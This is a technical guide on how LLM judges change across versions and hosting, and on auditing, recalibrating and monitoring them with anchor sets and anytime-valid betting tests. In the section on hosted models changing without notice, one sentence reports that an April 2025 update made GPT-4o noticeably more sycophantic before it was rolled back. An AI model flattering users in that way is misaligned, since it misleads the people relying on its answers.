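| Claude Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | −19 |
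| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Newer versions were not always closer to human graders. Sonnet 4.5 scored essays 56 points below the human reference on average. Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it, although it correlated slightly better with the human scores (0.53 versus 0.51). A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two equally good classes would have seen the average score fall by 133 points because of the switch alone. Nova moved closer to the reference, from 148 points below it to 23.

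### The same proposals before and after

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They used 348 machine-learning research proposals derived from conference submissions, along with reviewers' ratings and lists of weaknesses. They preregistered three comparisons between versions, fixing the prompts and analysis before collecting the scores. All the models were open, so Zhang and Yang could pin the exact weights. Both versions in each pair received the same prompt.

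Forty-eight of the proposals formed an *anchor set*, a fixed group of items with reference labels that both versions score. Twelve of these were clearly sound, 12 were clearly flawed and 24 were ordinary. The remaining proposals formed a wider pool. The researchers later added two pairs of commercially served models, whose weights they could not keep fixed.

The table gives the change in average score in standard deviations. Separation is the difference between the average scores of the sound and flawed anchors, divided by the spread within those groups.

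| Older to newer judge | Change on anchors | Change on wider pool | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B → 3.6 27B | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 27B → 4 31B | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter | 3.52 → 3.11 |
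| DeepSeek V4 Flash → V4 Pro | 0.42 more lenient | not tested | 1.78 → 2.12 |

Newer judges were not reliably stricter. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than its predecessor on both sets, and much better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, giving the anchors an average score of 5.25, compared with GPT-5.4's 5.96.

It is unclear whether Gemma became stricter or more lenient overall. The 95% interval for the pool runs from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter, and the anchor result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Although the average change was small, Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of proposals that reviewers rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they rated highest.

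Mistral's average is also misleading because Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. Its replies otherwise looked normal. All of them were readable, and each explanation discussed the particular proposal. When asked only for a list of defects, the new version separated sound from flawed proposals better than the old one, so it could still find problems but no longer gave different scores because of them.

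Changing the temperature made no difference, but rewording the prompt partly restored the spread. With a paraphrased prompt, the standard deviation of Mistral Small 3.2's scores on the anchors rose from 0.31 to 0.53. The old version's was 0.94 with the original prompt. The collapse was also specific to the task. When the same two versions reviewed 48 pieces of code, the new one was much more lenient (by 0.79 standard deviations) but separated correct from faulty code about as well as the old one. Qwen's clear shift on proposals nearly disappeared on code. A developer who uses one judge for two tasks therefore has to test the replacement on both.

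A newer version might also score differently because it knows more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same short list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap between versions by only about 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts in the same format narrowed it at least as much. But the facts covered few of the weaknesses that reviewers had identified, so expert notes might have had a larger effect.

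### Shifted level, changed order and lost resolution

Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change. In this invented example, an old judge and three possible replacements score the same five chatbot answers from 1 to 10.

| Answer | Old judge | Shifted level | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
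| E | 8 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Average | 5.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The average rises by one point in every case, so a developer who checked only the average would treat all three replacements alike.

With a shifted level, where the new judge scores every answer 1 point higher, subtracting 1 from each new score recovers the old scores. If the pass mark was 6, raising it to 7 passes the same two answers as before (D and E). Adjusting scores this way is called *recalibration*.

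No conversion works when the new judge ranks the answers in a different order. The old judge gave B and C the same score, so any rule based on the old scores must also give them the same converted score, but the new judge gave them a 4 and an 8. The new judge also reversed the order of A and B. Only rescoring the answers with the new judge shows how they now rank.

If the new judge distinguishes fewer levels of quality than the old one, it might give a 7 to four answers that the old judge scored 5, 7 or 8. Converting the new scores to the old scale can't restore those differences, because every 7 converts to the same score.

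Zhang and Yang express the three kinds of change in one formula for the score that version v gives to item x:

```
score_v(x) = g_v( w_v · z(x) + b_v )
```

Here z(x) is a list of assessments of the item on separate criteria, w_v is the weight of each criterion, b_v is a constant, and g_v converts the total to the scoring scale. Changing b_v shifts scores up or down, changing the relative weights can change how items rank, and flattening g_v makes items harder to tell apart by their scores.

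For example, suppose one answer deserves 8 for accuracy and 4 for completeness, and another deserves 5 and 8. A judge that gives accuracy 70% of the weight scores them 6.8 and 5.9. A judge that gives it 40% scores them 5.6 and 6.8, which reverses their order. This is a simplification because it assumes that both versions assess each criterion identically.

### How well recalibration works on real scores

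The simplest recalibration adds the same number to every score. A linear one also adjusts for a difference in spread:

```
Constant: converted = new + (mean_old − mean_new)
Linear:   converted = mean_old + (SD_old / SD_new) × (new − mean_new)
```

The developer calculates the means and standard deviations from items that both versions have scored. Human scores can replace the old judge's, which puts every version on the same human scale and avoids preserving the old judge's bias.

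*LLM Judges as Raters* tested recalibration to human scores on held-out essays. Correcting scores by a constant estimated from ten essays reduced the root-mean-square error, averaged over the judges, from 191 points to 167. Estimating the constant from 100 essays reduced it to 160. The linear method reached 154, but the difference was too small to show which method was better. Recalibrating Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on 100 essays each removed the false 133-point decline. The remaining error would be within 13 points in 95% of cases.

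The recalibrated scores are good enough for an average but not for decisions about individual students. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before recalibration. Afterward it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions still differed from the human reference.

Zhang and Yang instead converted old scores to the new version's scale, with similarly limited results. For Qwen, a linear conversion fitted on 40 anchors lowered the average error in predicting the new scores only from 0.83 to 0.81 points. For Gemma, every method they tried raised the error, from 1.01 to at least 1.20. This was to be expected, since scores for weak and strong proposals had changed in opposite directions. The anchors added to the error because Gemma 3 had scored them all between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to estimate a slope.

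Recalibration helped GPT-5.5 more. On 33% of the pool, the two GPT versions disagreed about whether a proposal reached the pass mark of 6, and recalibration reduced this to 19%.

A newer judge can rank results differently from the old one because it is more accurate. Of the six open judges, Gemma 4 gave scores that correlated most strongly with the reviewers' soundness ratings (0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others), and its ranking was very different from Gemma 3's. Forcing its scores to match Gemma 3's would lose that improvement.

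### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to find out which kind of change has occurred. Scoring 48 anchors twice with each version takes 192 calls. Their own tests on the GPT and DeepSeek pairs used three runs per version, or 288 calls.

1. Choose anchors from the task the judge will actually do, including clearly good, clearly bad and ordinary items.
2. Score them at least twice with both versions, using the same prompt and settings.
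3. Check for lost resolution. If the new version gives more than half of the items the same score, or its separation is below 0.30, do not deploy it.
4. Check for a changed order. Calculate the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two versions, and between repeated runs of each version. If the correlation between versions is lower than both of the others, rescore the old items with the new judge or keep the old judge.
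5. Check for a shifted level. If the versions disagree on more than 10% of pass/fail decisions, recalibrate on the anchors.

The order of the checks matters because recalibrating first could produce a normal-looking average from a judge that no longer distinguishes between items.

About 24 anchors reproduced the full diagnosis at least 94% of the time for Qwen and Gemma. The anchors had to vary in quality. With only eight anchors chosen without regard to quality, the researchers could not calculate a separation for 62% of the samples. The number needed also depends on the smallest shift that would matter. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, rescoring 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift in Opus took about 100.

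The thresholds are less well tested than the procedure. Zhang and Yang chose them by convention and wrote them down formally only after seeing data from the three open pairs, so the rule's success on those pairs is weak evidence. The GPT and DeepSeek pairs were independent tests, but the advice for both was to recalibrate, so neither tested whether the audit would catch a collapsed judge or a changed order in a new case.

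Some of the thresholds need adjusting to the task. On a pass/fail scale, one score always covers at least half of the items, so the limit in step 3 makes no sense there. It can be too strict even on longer scales. With the paraphrased prompt, the *old* Mistral judge would have failed because it gave 60% of the anchors the same score, even though its separation was good, at 1.17. Before rejecting a new version, a developer can compare its most common score with the old version's and with the human labels. The separation limit can be too lenient. Mistral Small 3.2 had a separation of 0.24, so close to the limit that the check flagged it in only 51% of resamples of the anchors.

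The anchors can also overestimate or underestimate a shift. For GPT, pass/fail disagreement was 12.5% on the anchors and 33% on the pool, probably because half of the anchors were clear cases far from the pass mark. For Gemma, the average changed more on the anchors than on the pool. A developer whose result is near a threshold should therefore test a larger sample of ordinary items. The audit has no threshold for the average, so a developer who reports averages should also compare the two judges' averages.

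### Why Qwen fails the order check

Step 4, taken literally, would have ruled out recalibrating Qwen. The table shows how closely two rankings of the pool matched, both when the same version ran twice and when the version changed. The last column shows how many more of the top 30% of proposals changed after a version change than after a rerun.

| Pair | Old version rerun | New version rerun | Old vs. new | Extra change in the top 30% |
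|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 12 points |
| Gemma | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 35 points |
| Mistral | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 14 points |
| GPT | not measured | 0.82 | 0.66 | 9 points |

Qwen's 0.61 is below both of its rerun figures, so the protocol calls for rescoring. Zhang and Yang instead treat Qwen as a case for recalibration, because the rule they applied to all five pairs, as the appendices show, uses only separation and pass/fail disagreement and omits the rank comparison. They describe Qwen as *mainly* a shift in level, and say recalibration can correct its average score but not its individual scores.

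This explains the inconsistency but doesn't remove it. The GPT pair would also fail the order check, because the two versions' scores on the anchors correlated at 0.85, while reruns of each version correlated at 0.89 and 0.92. Of the four pairs with rerun data for both versions, the Mistral pair would stop at step 3 and the other three at step 4, so none would reach recalibration.

Step 4 doesn't account for chance or for the size of the change. Switching versions changed Qwen's ranking only slightly more than rerunning the same version would have. The researchers measured the gap between Qwen's versions on each proposal twice, and the two sets of gaps correlated at only 0.25, so most of the apparent change on individual proposals was noise. For Gemma the correlation was 0.81, so the new version did judge particular proposals differently.

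A developer in Qwen's position can choose between recalibrating and rescoring based on how they use the scores. Recalibration is reasonable for tracking an average, but it can't correct a ranking, because a conversion that keeps higher scores higher doesn't change the order. If the scores decide which items are selected, the developer should rescore the items, or at least those near the cutoff.

The Mistral figures also require caution. Zhang and Yang report that switching to the new version replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, but 86% of pairs were tied, so the result depends heavily on the tie-breaking rule. Their appendix figures imply that about 34% were replaced, on a somewhat smaller pool. Choosing the top 30% at random would replace about 70%.

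Switching to another model family usually changed the results more than switching to a newer version. Across 12 such family switches between the open judges, 40% to 77% of the items in the top 30% changed, and the average moved by up to 1.6 standard deviations.

### Keeping an old judge for newer models' answers

Keeping the old judge avoids a break in the scores, but the answers it judges keep changing. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that had been fine-tuned, meaning given extra training on examples of judging. It measured how well they handle answers from models newer or older than those in their training data.

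The older answering models included Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, and the newer ones included Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer by the same model to the same olympiad-style mathematics problem. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders, so guessing would succeed about 25% of the time. The table shows accuracy on the older models' answers, then on the newer models' answers, for problems that were not in the training data.

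| Judge | No judge training | Trained on older answers | Trained on newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8%, 27.8% | 39.4%, 33.9% | 39.6%, 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 33.8%, 29.1% | 56.4%, 54.9% | 57.2%, 59.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 40.8%, 38.0% | 68.6%, 65.4% | 66.3%, 69.7% |

These judges were fine-tuned on pairs of good and bad verdicts, a method called direct preference optimization. Those trained on older answers did worse on newer ones. Retraining on newer answers raised accuracy on them by 4.3 to 7.0 points and lowered accuracy on older answers by at most 2.3 points. A fine-tuned judge therefore needs retraining as the models it judges improve, and the retrained judge can usually judge older answers too.

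The paper's results table shows no clear effect of judge size. The 24B judge gained 4.4 points with this method, while the largest gain, 7.6 points, came from Ministral 8B with a different training method. The paper's text attributes the 7.6 points to the 24B judge and concludes that larger judges benefit more.

The first column matters most for developers who only prompt their judge. Even without any judge training, all three models were 2.7 to 4.7 points less accurate on newer answers than on older ones to the same problems, apparently because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. The evidence is limited to small judges that were not far above chance, and to questions with a verifiable answer.

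An old judge's mistakes also make up a larger share of the measured failures as the answering models improve. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 4% of correct answers and catches every wrong one. If a chatbot is right half the time, the judge fails 52 of every 100 answers on average, 2 of them wrongly. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, the judge fails 8.8 of every 100, and 3.8 of those failures, or 43%, are wrong. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026) studies this problem on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems on which the best models at the time already scored around 85%.

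### Choosing a baseline model for pairwise judging

Some pairwise tests save money by comparing every model with one fixed opponent instead of with every other model. Researchers also call this opponent an anchor, but "baseline model" avoids confusion with anchors that are sets of items. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried each of 22 models as the baseline on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, using five judges.

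The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. If two models both lose to a very strong baseline on a prompt, that prompt doesn't show which of them is better. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 22, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, an average of 45% of comparisons against o3 distinguished between two models, compared with 61% against o3 Mini. The ranking based on o3 had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from all possible pairs, while the one based on Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, reached 0.96.

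The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. The best and worst baselines differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in correlation with human rankings, depending on the judge, while the best and worst judges differed by 0.18 when they compared all pairs.

Even with a good baseline, many prompts don't distinguish the two models being compared. Detecting that one model beats another 55% of the time takes about 617 prompts that do, so the full test set needs roughly 1,010 prompts with the best baseline and 1,370 with o3. Arena-Hard has too few prompts for either baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs directly when there are only two or three models. With more models, a trial on ten prompts and at least three models was enough to identify the worst baselines.

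A baseline of average strength becomes a weak one as newer models join the comparison, so developers have to replace it occasionally. They should not replace the judge at the same time, because a change in win rates could then come from either replacement.

### The order of work for a replacement

1. **Save the old judge's results while it is still available.** Run it on the anchor set three times and keep the raw replies, the prompt, the settings and the number of unreadable replies. During the essay study, the provider cut off the researcher's access to Claude Sonnet 4 between two rounds of data collection.
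2. **Run the new version with the unchanged prompt.** Set the reasoning effort explicitly, since the default may have changed, and check that the program can read every verdict.
3. **Compare both versions with human labels.** Count false passes and false failures separately. If the new version is no better and the old one will remain available, there may be no reason to switch.
4. **Run the audit.** If the new version has lost resolution, reword the prompt and try again before giving up on the model.
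5. **Retest the prompting techniques** in the order shown below, changing one at a time.
6. **Repeat the audit with the final prompt,** on items that played no part in choosing it. Mistral's results show that a paraphrase alone can change how a judge uses the scale, so an audit of the old prompt doesn't cover the new one.
7. **Recalibrate, rescore or start a new series.** Recalibrate if only the level moved and the scores feed an average or a pass rate. Rescore stored answers if individual results or rankings matter. If neither is practical, report the old and new scores as separate series.
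8. **Run both versions side by side on live items for a short time,** and mark the date of the switch on every chart that includes it.

| Technique | When to retest it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning instructions | First, especially if the new model has built-in reasoning and the old one did not | Whether the verdicts are as accurate without the instruction |
| In-context examples | Next, whenever the balance of false passes and false failures has changed | Whether examples that corrected the old judge's leniency make the new one too strict |
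| Scale | Last, if scores bunch together or the rubric's levels no longer match the scores | Whether another scale separates the labeled items better |

Reasoning comes first because it can change how the judge applies everything else in the prompt. The scale comes last because changing it makes old and new scores harder to compare. A developer who already wants a different scale should still change it now, since replacing the judge interrupts the series of scores anyway and changing the scale later would interrupt it again.

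## Monitoring a judge in continuous use

Suppose the library chatbot's average score falls from 4.1 to 3.8 over two weeks in which nobody on the team changed anything. The chatbot's answers may have become worse, patrons may have started asking harder questions, or the judge may have become stricter. The developer doesn't know whether the judge changed, whereas after a planned replacement they would know when it did.

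MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had this problem when a vendor upgraded the model behind one of its judges. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in one day, and that staff spent considerable time confirming that the product had not got worse.

A developer who suspects that a judge's scoring has changed can have it rescore some stored answers. If the new scores are lower than the original ones by more than the normal variation between runs, the judge has changed. Continuous monitoring runs the same kind of check routinely, before anyone suspects a change.

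### How a hosted model can change without notice

The model name in a request may be an alias, which the provider can point at a different model. Google Cloud documents Gemini aliases that switch automatically to the newest stable version, and OpenAI's *Changelog* notes that `gpt-5.6` points to GPT-5.6 Sol. A consumer product's name is even less specific. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic without changing its name, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began rolling the update back three days later.

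Requesting a fixed version avoids this, but it fixes only part of the system. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind a model ID never change. It makes no such promise about the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, and says that updates to these occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. (Aliases for Claude models older than the 4.6 generation can also move to a newer version.)

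The differences are sometimes significant. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025, without a new model release. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes from outside. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models and recorded the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply. These numbers vary a little between identical requests, so they compared averages over 24 requests with averages over the next 24. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, which many companies host. They found none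 on the 19 models they tracked through OpenAI's own service, but one on GPT-4o served through Microsoft's Azure. None of the four providers they contacted gave details.

At GPT-4.1 prices, this check costs about $0.14 a year per model. However, only 23% of the models reached through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. The check also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether a judge's verdicts have changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists other possible causes of a detected change, including extra training, a changed system prompt and quantization (storing the weights less precisely). When the check raises an alarm, a developer can rescore labeled items straight away.

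Fixed versions also expire. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for the original GPT-5 and o3 versions. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may give only about two weeks for preview models.

### A fixed set of answers for the current judge

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tests a method for telling a changed judge from a worse product. It runs two monitors side by side.

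The first monitor tracks the product's quality. A cheap judge scores every new item, and an expensive judge scores a random 30% of them. The monitor combines both sets of scores and raises an alarm if the result for any combination of topic and criterion falls clearly below its normal level.

The second monitor checks the expensive judge against an anchor set of 200 items with human scores. After every fifth new item, the current judge rescores one anchor chosen at random. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a shift in the judge's scores on them reflects a change in the judge rather than the product.

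Monitoring still requires a rule for when a shift is too large to be chance. A common approach is to run an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores each time a new one arrives. When nothing has changed, a single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests on overlapping windows are not independent, so the risk grows more slowly, but it keeps growing for as long as the monitor runs.

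### Testing by betting

Li's monitor instead places a series of small imaginary bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after each anchor:

```
g = (judge score − human score + 1) / 2

Bet on a harsher judge:        new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (g₀ − g))
Bet on a more lenient judge:   new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (g − g₀))
```

Scores run from 0 to 1, and g₀ is the average of g over all the anchors when monitoring began. The size of the bet, λ, can depend on earlier anchors but not on the one about to arrive. (The paper's text describes the two directions the wrong way round, but its formula matches the one here.)

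In this invented example, the monitor bets on a harsher judge, with g₀ at 0.5 and λ fixed at 1.

| Anchor | Human score | Judge score | g | Stake multiplied by | New stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.31 |

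If the judge scored every anchor 0.2 too low, the stake would grow by 10% each time and pass 100 after 49 anchors.

If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, so the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average. Someone who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching $100, no matter how long they play. The developer can thus check the stake after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm, which makes the test what statisticians call *anytime-valid*. Li's monitor runs ten bets, one for each direction on each of five criteria, and raises an alarm when any stake reaches 100, so the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 10%.

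### Deciding which one changed

A stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, so it can set off the product alarm first. Li's rule therefore waits for a number of further items, called the guard window, before attributing the drop to the product.

| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither | No change |
| Anchor alarm only | Judge |
| Both, with the anchor alarm first or within the guard window | Judge |
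| Product alarm, with no anchor alarm by the end of the guard window | Product |

A "judge" verdict means that the developer can't trust the product scores until they have dealt with the change in the judge. The product may have changed too. A "product" verdict could also mean that users have started asking harder questions.

### What Li's tests found

Li built streams of 1,200 items from HelpSteer2 and from TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the original judge. At item 300, Li either gave it a stricter prompt or replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. In half of the stricter-prompt runs, the product also got worse. The table shows how often the verdict was correct. When both the judge and the product had changed, "judge" counted as correct.

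| What changed | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Judge version | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Judge prompt (guard window of 300 items) | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Product only | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The paper's text gives the TL;DR result for the stricter prompt as 240 of 240, but its table contains only 120 runs.

The method never attributed the effect of the new judge version to the product, partly because the product monitor looks only for falling scores and a more lenient judge mostly raises them. The stricter prompt is a harder test because it tends to lower scores. On HelpSteer2, the method wrongly attributed that prompt's effect to the product in 29 of 120 runs with a guard window of 50 items and in 10 of 120 with a window of 300.

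Li also ran two older methods on the same anchor scores. The first repeats a significance test on recent scores. Li calls it the industry default but cites no evidence for this. The second, Page–Hinkley, adds up deviations from the average and needs a threshold tuned on streams without a change.

| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams (HelpSteer2, TL;DR) | New judge version detected (HelpSteer2, TL;DR) |
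|---|---|---|
| Repeated significance test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% |
| Betting | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% |

The 97% apparently differs from the 60 of 60 above because two of those 60 alarms came before the judge changed.

The betting method is slow. On HelpSteer2, the typical alarm for the new version came 498 items after the change, or about 100 rescored anchors. For a chatbot with 50 graded answers a day, that would be a delay of ten days. Using fewer anchors makes detection much worse. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 items, the monitor detected the new version in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

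### Costs and limits of the method

Li gives costs as a percentage of what it would cost to have the expensive judge score every item. The cheap judge costs 12.5%, the 30% sample 30% and the anchors 20%, for a total of about 63%. The total was 68% to 71% with the wide guard window that produced the result of 110 of 120. A cheaper setup cost 21% but missed most declines in the product. For a developer whose only judge already scores every answer, rescoring an anchor after every fifth answer adds 20% to the cost. None of these figures includes the cost of the human labels.

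The evidence comes from one researcher, two datasets and judges from a single company, and the change came at the same point in every stream. The size of each bet depends on all earlier anchors, so a monitor that has run for a year without a change would probably react more slowly than one that has processed only 300 items.

The guarantee against false alarms also assumes that g₀ is exact. Li calculates g₀ from one stored set of scores, so it is exact only if an unchanged judge would give the same scores again. Real judges' scores vary between runs. A small error in g₀ looks like a small permanent change in the judge, and a monitor that runs long enough may eventually report it. Scoring every anchor several times at the start would reduce this error.

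The monitor tracks only the judge's average score for each criterion. A large change can nearly cancel out in an average, as it did in Zhang and Yang's Gemma results, so a developer should also check the anchors' ranking and spread from time to time.

The human scores are the same before and after a change, so they cancel out of the average shift. To detect a change, a developer could subtract the judge's original score for each anchor instead of the human score, and the result would probably be less noisy. The human scores are still needed to decide whether the changed judge is better or worse.

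### When anchors and human standards go out of date

Fixed anchors gradually stop resembling the answers the product produces. A judge can score the old anchors exactly as before and still do badly on a new kind of question, and detecting that requires new human labels.

Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe how Netflix collected human ratings while testing short explanations of why it recommends a title. Each week, at least three people rated each of about 300 new explanations, with extra weight on newly added titles. The majority label served as the correct answer. The system raised an alert if the judge's agreement with the majority was more than two standard deviations below the raters' own average. An alert would start a revision of the rubric, which a person had to approve, and the team kept the old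 rubric in case the new one failed.

This limit adjusts for weeks in which the items are hard, but with only three raters, one careless rater can also lower it sharply. If the raters catch 95%, 90% and 88% of the bad explanations, the judge must catch at least 84%. If the third rater is careless and catches only 70%, the judge needs to catch only 59%. The judge stayed within the limit throughout the five-week test, so the alert never went off in real use. Reading the weekly sample still revealed problems that the agreement figures did not show, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts.

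The people who supply fresh labels may also change how they rate. In Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, 63 researchers each rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two ratings agreed only moderately, with an ICC of 0.586. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01. Despite its title, the study is better evidence that individual ratings are noisy than that standards moved in one direction.

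The study also shows how such a shift could mislead a developer. Zhang and colleagues tuned an LLM judge on the first round of ratings and used it to pick AI-generated ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, an apparent improvement, but the repeated idea's rating had risen by more. Correcting for this changed the difference to −0.16 (interval −0.77 to 0.45). Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated items in every round of human rating. If the ratings of those items change, the developer knows that the raters, and not only the judge, may have changed.

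### Reducing false alarms at MagicSchool

As real failures become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of a judge's flags, and that share can become too high even if the judge never changes.

MagicSchool's judges had this problem. When a second model reviewed 140,000 failures that they had reported over six months, it did not confirm 94% of them. Rohlfs and colleagues then revised 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or a mathematical error. They made three kinds of change:

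- Most of the judges now run three to five times on the same response, and flag it only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, so most responses still need only about one call.
- Each judge uses whichever model worked best for it: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5.
- Most rubrics now reserve a fail for clear or serious cases. The old rubric for excessive praise could fail a response for three phrases of praise. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must also dominate the response and crowd out the teaching.

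The team tested the old and new judges on 2,482 responses to invented prompts. One response can receive flags from several judges.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that reviewers confirmed | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags confirmed) | 0.6% | 49% |

The new rubrics probably caused most of the drop in flags. For three of the judges, moving from one run to three with the same rubric cut flags by only about 40%, and the team's records also suggest that the rubrics were the main cause. Requiring a unanimous fail also makes a judge miss more borderline failures. If a judge catches such a failure on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, all five runs will catch it only 59% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this because the flags go to analysts who decide how to improve the product. They say the rule would be wrong for a system that protects students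 in real time.

The improvement in precision was also uneven across judges. Two judges that look for truncated or malformed responses produced 30 of the 88 flags, all of them correct. The other 19 judges had a precision of only 22% (13 of 58).

The team tuned and tested the judges on the same 2,482 responses, so the judges may do worse on new ones. Reviewers checked only the flagged responses, so nobody knows how many failures the judges missed. Fixed rules settled part of the first audit, while people checked every flag in the second. The responses came directly from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than from MagicSchool's products, where precision will depend on how common real failures are.

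A second set of 570 invented responses contained severe, obvious failures. The new judges caught all of them, whereas the old ones caught between 73% and 100%, depending on the judge. This is good evidence that the judges still catch obvious failures under the softer rubrics, but weak evidence that they catch moderate ones, because the team left out every borderline case. Some judges had only 12 test cases, and a perfect score on 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

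Rerunning both sets regularly would also help detect changes in the judge. A stricter judge would flag more of the ordinary responses. A more lenient one would barely change that number, because the judges already flag so few, but it might start to miss some of the severe failures.

### What to record with every score

A developer can investigate a change in scores only if they know how each score came about. The record for each score should contain the following:

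| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The answer, the question and the product version | The developer can rescore the answer later and compare product versions |
| The exact model version, the company serving it, and the date and time | An alias can move, and two companies can serve the same model differently |
| The full prompt, including the rubric, examples and any reference answer | Small edits can make a judge stricter or more lenient |
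| The scale and the pass mark | A 4 out of 5 and a 4 out of 10 look the same in a database |
| The settings, including reasoning effort, temperature and token limit | Defaults change between models |
| The raw reply and the version of the parser (the program that extracts the score) | A parser error can look like a change in the judge |
| The number of runs and how the system combined them | A unanimous panel passes more answers than a single run |
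| The latest anchor results and their date | They show how the judge was scoring at the time |

The developer should save the model name they requested and, if the service reports it, the model version that handled the request. They should also keep the full text of the prompt in their own files, not just a link to the provider's copy. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026. After that date, a record with only a prompt's ID would no longer show what the judge had been asked to do.
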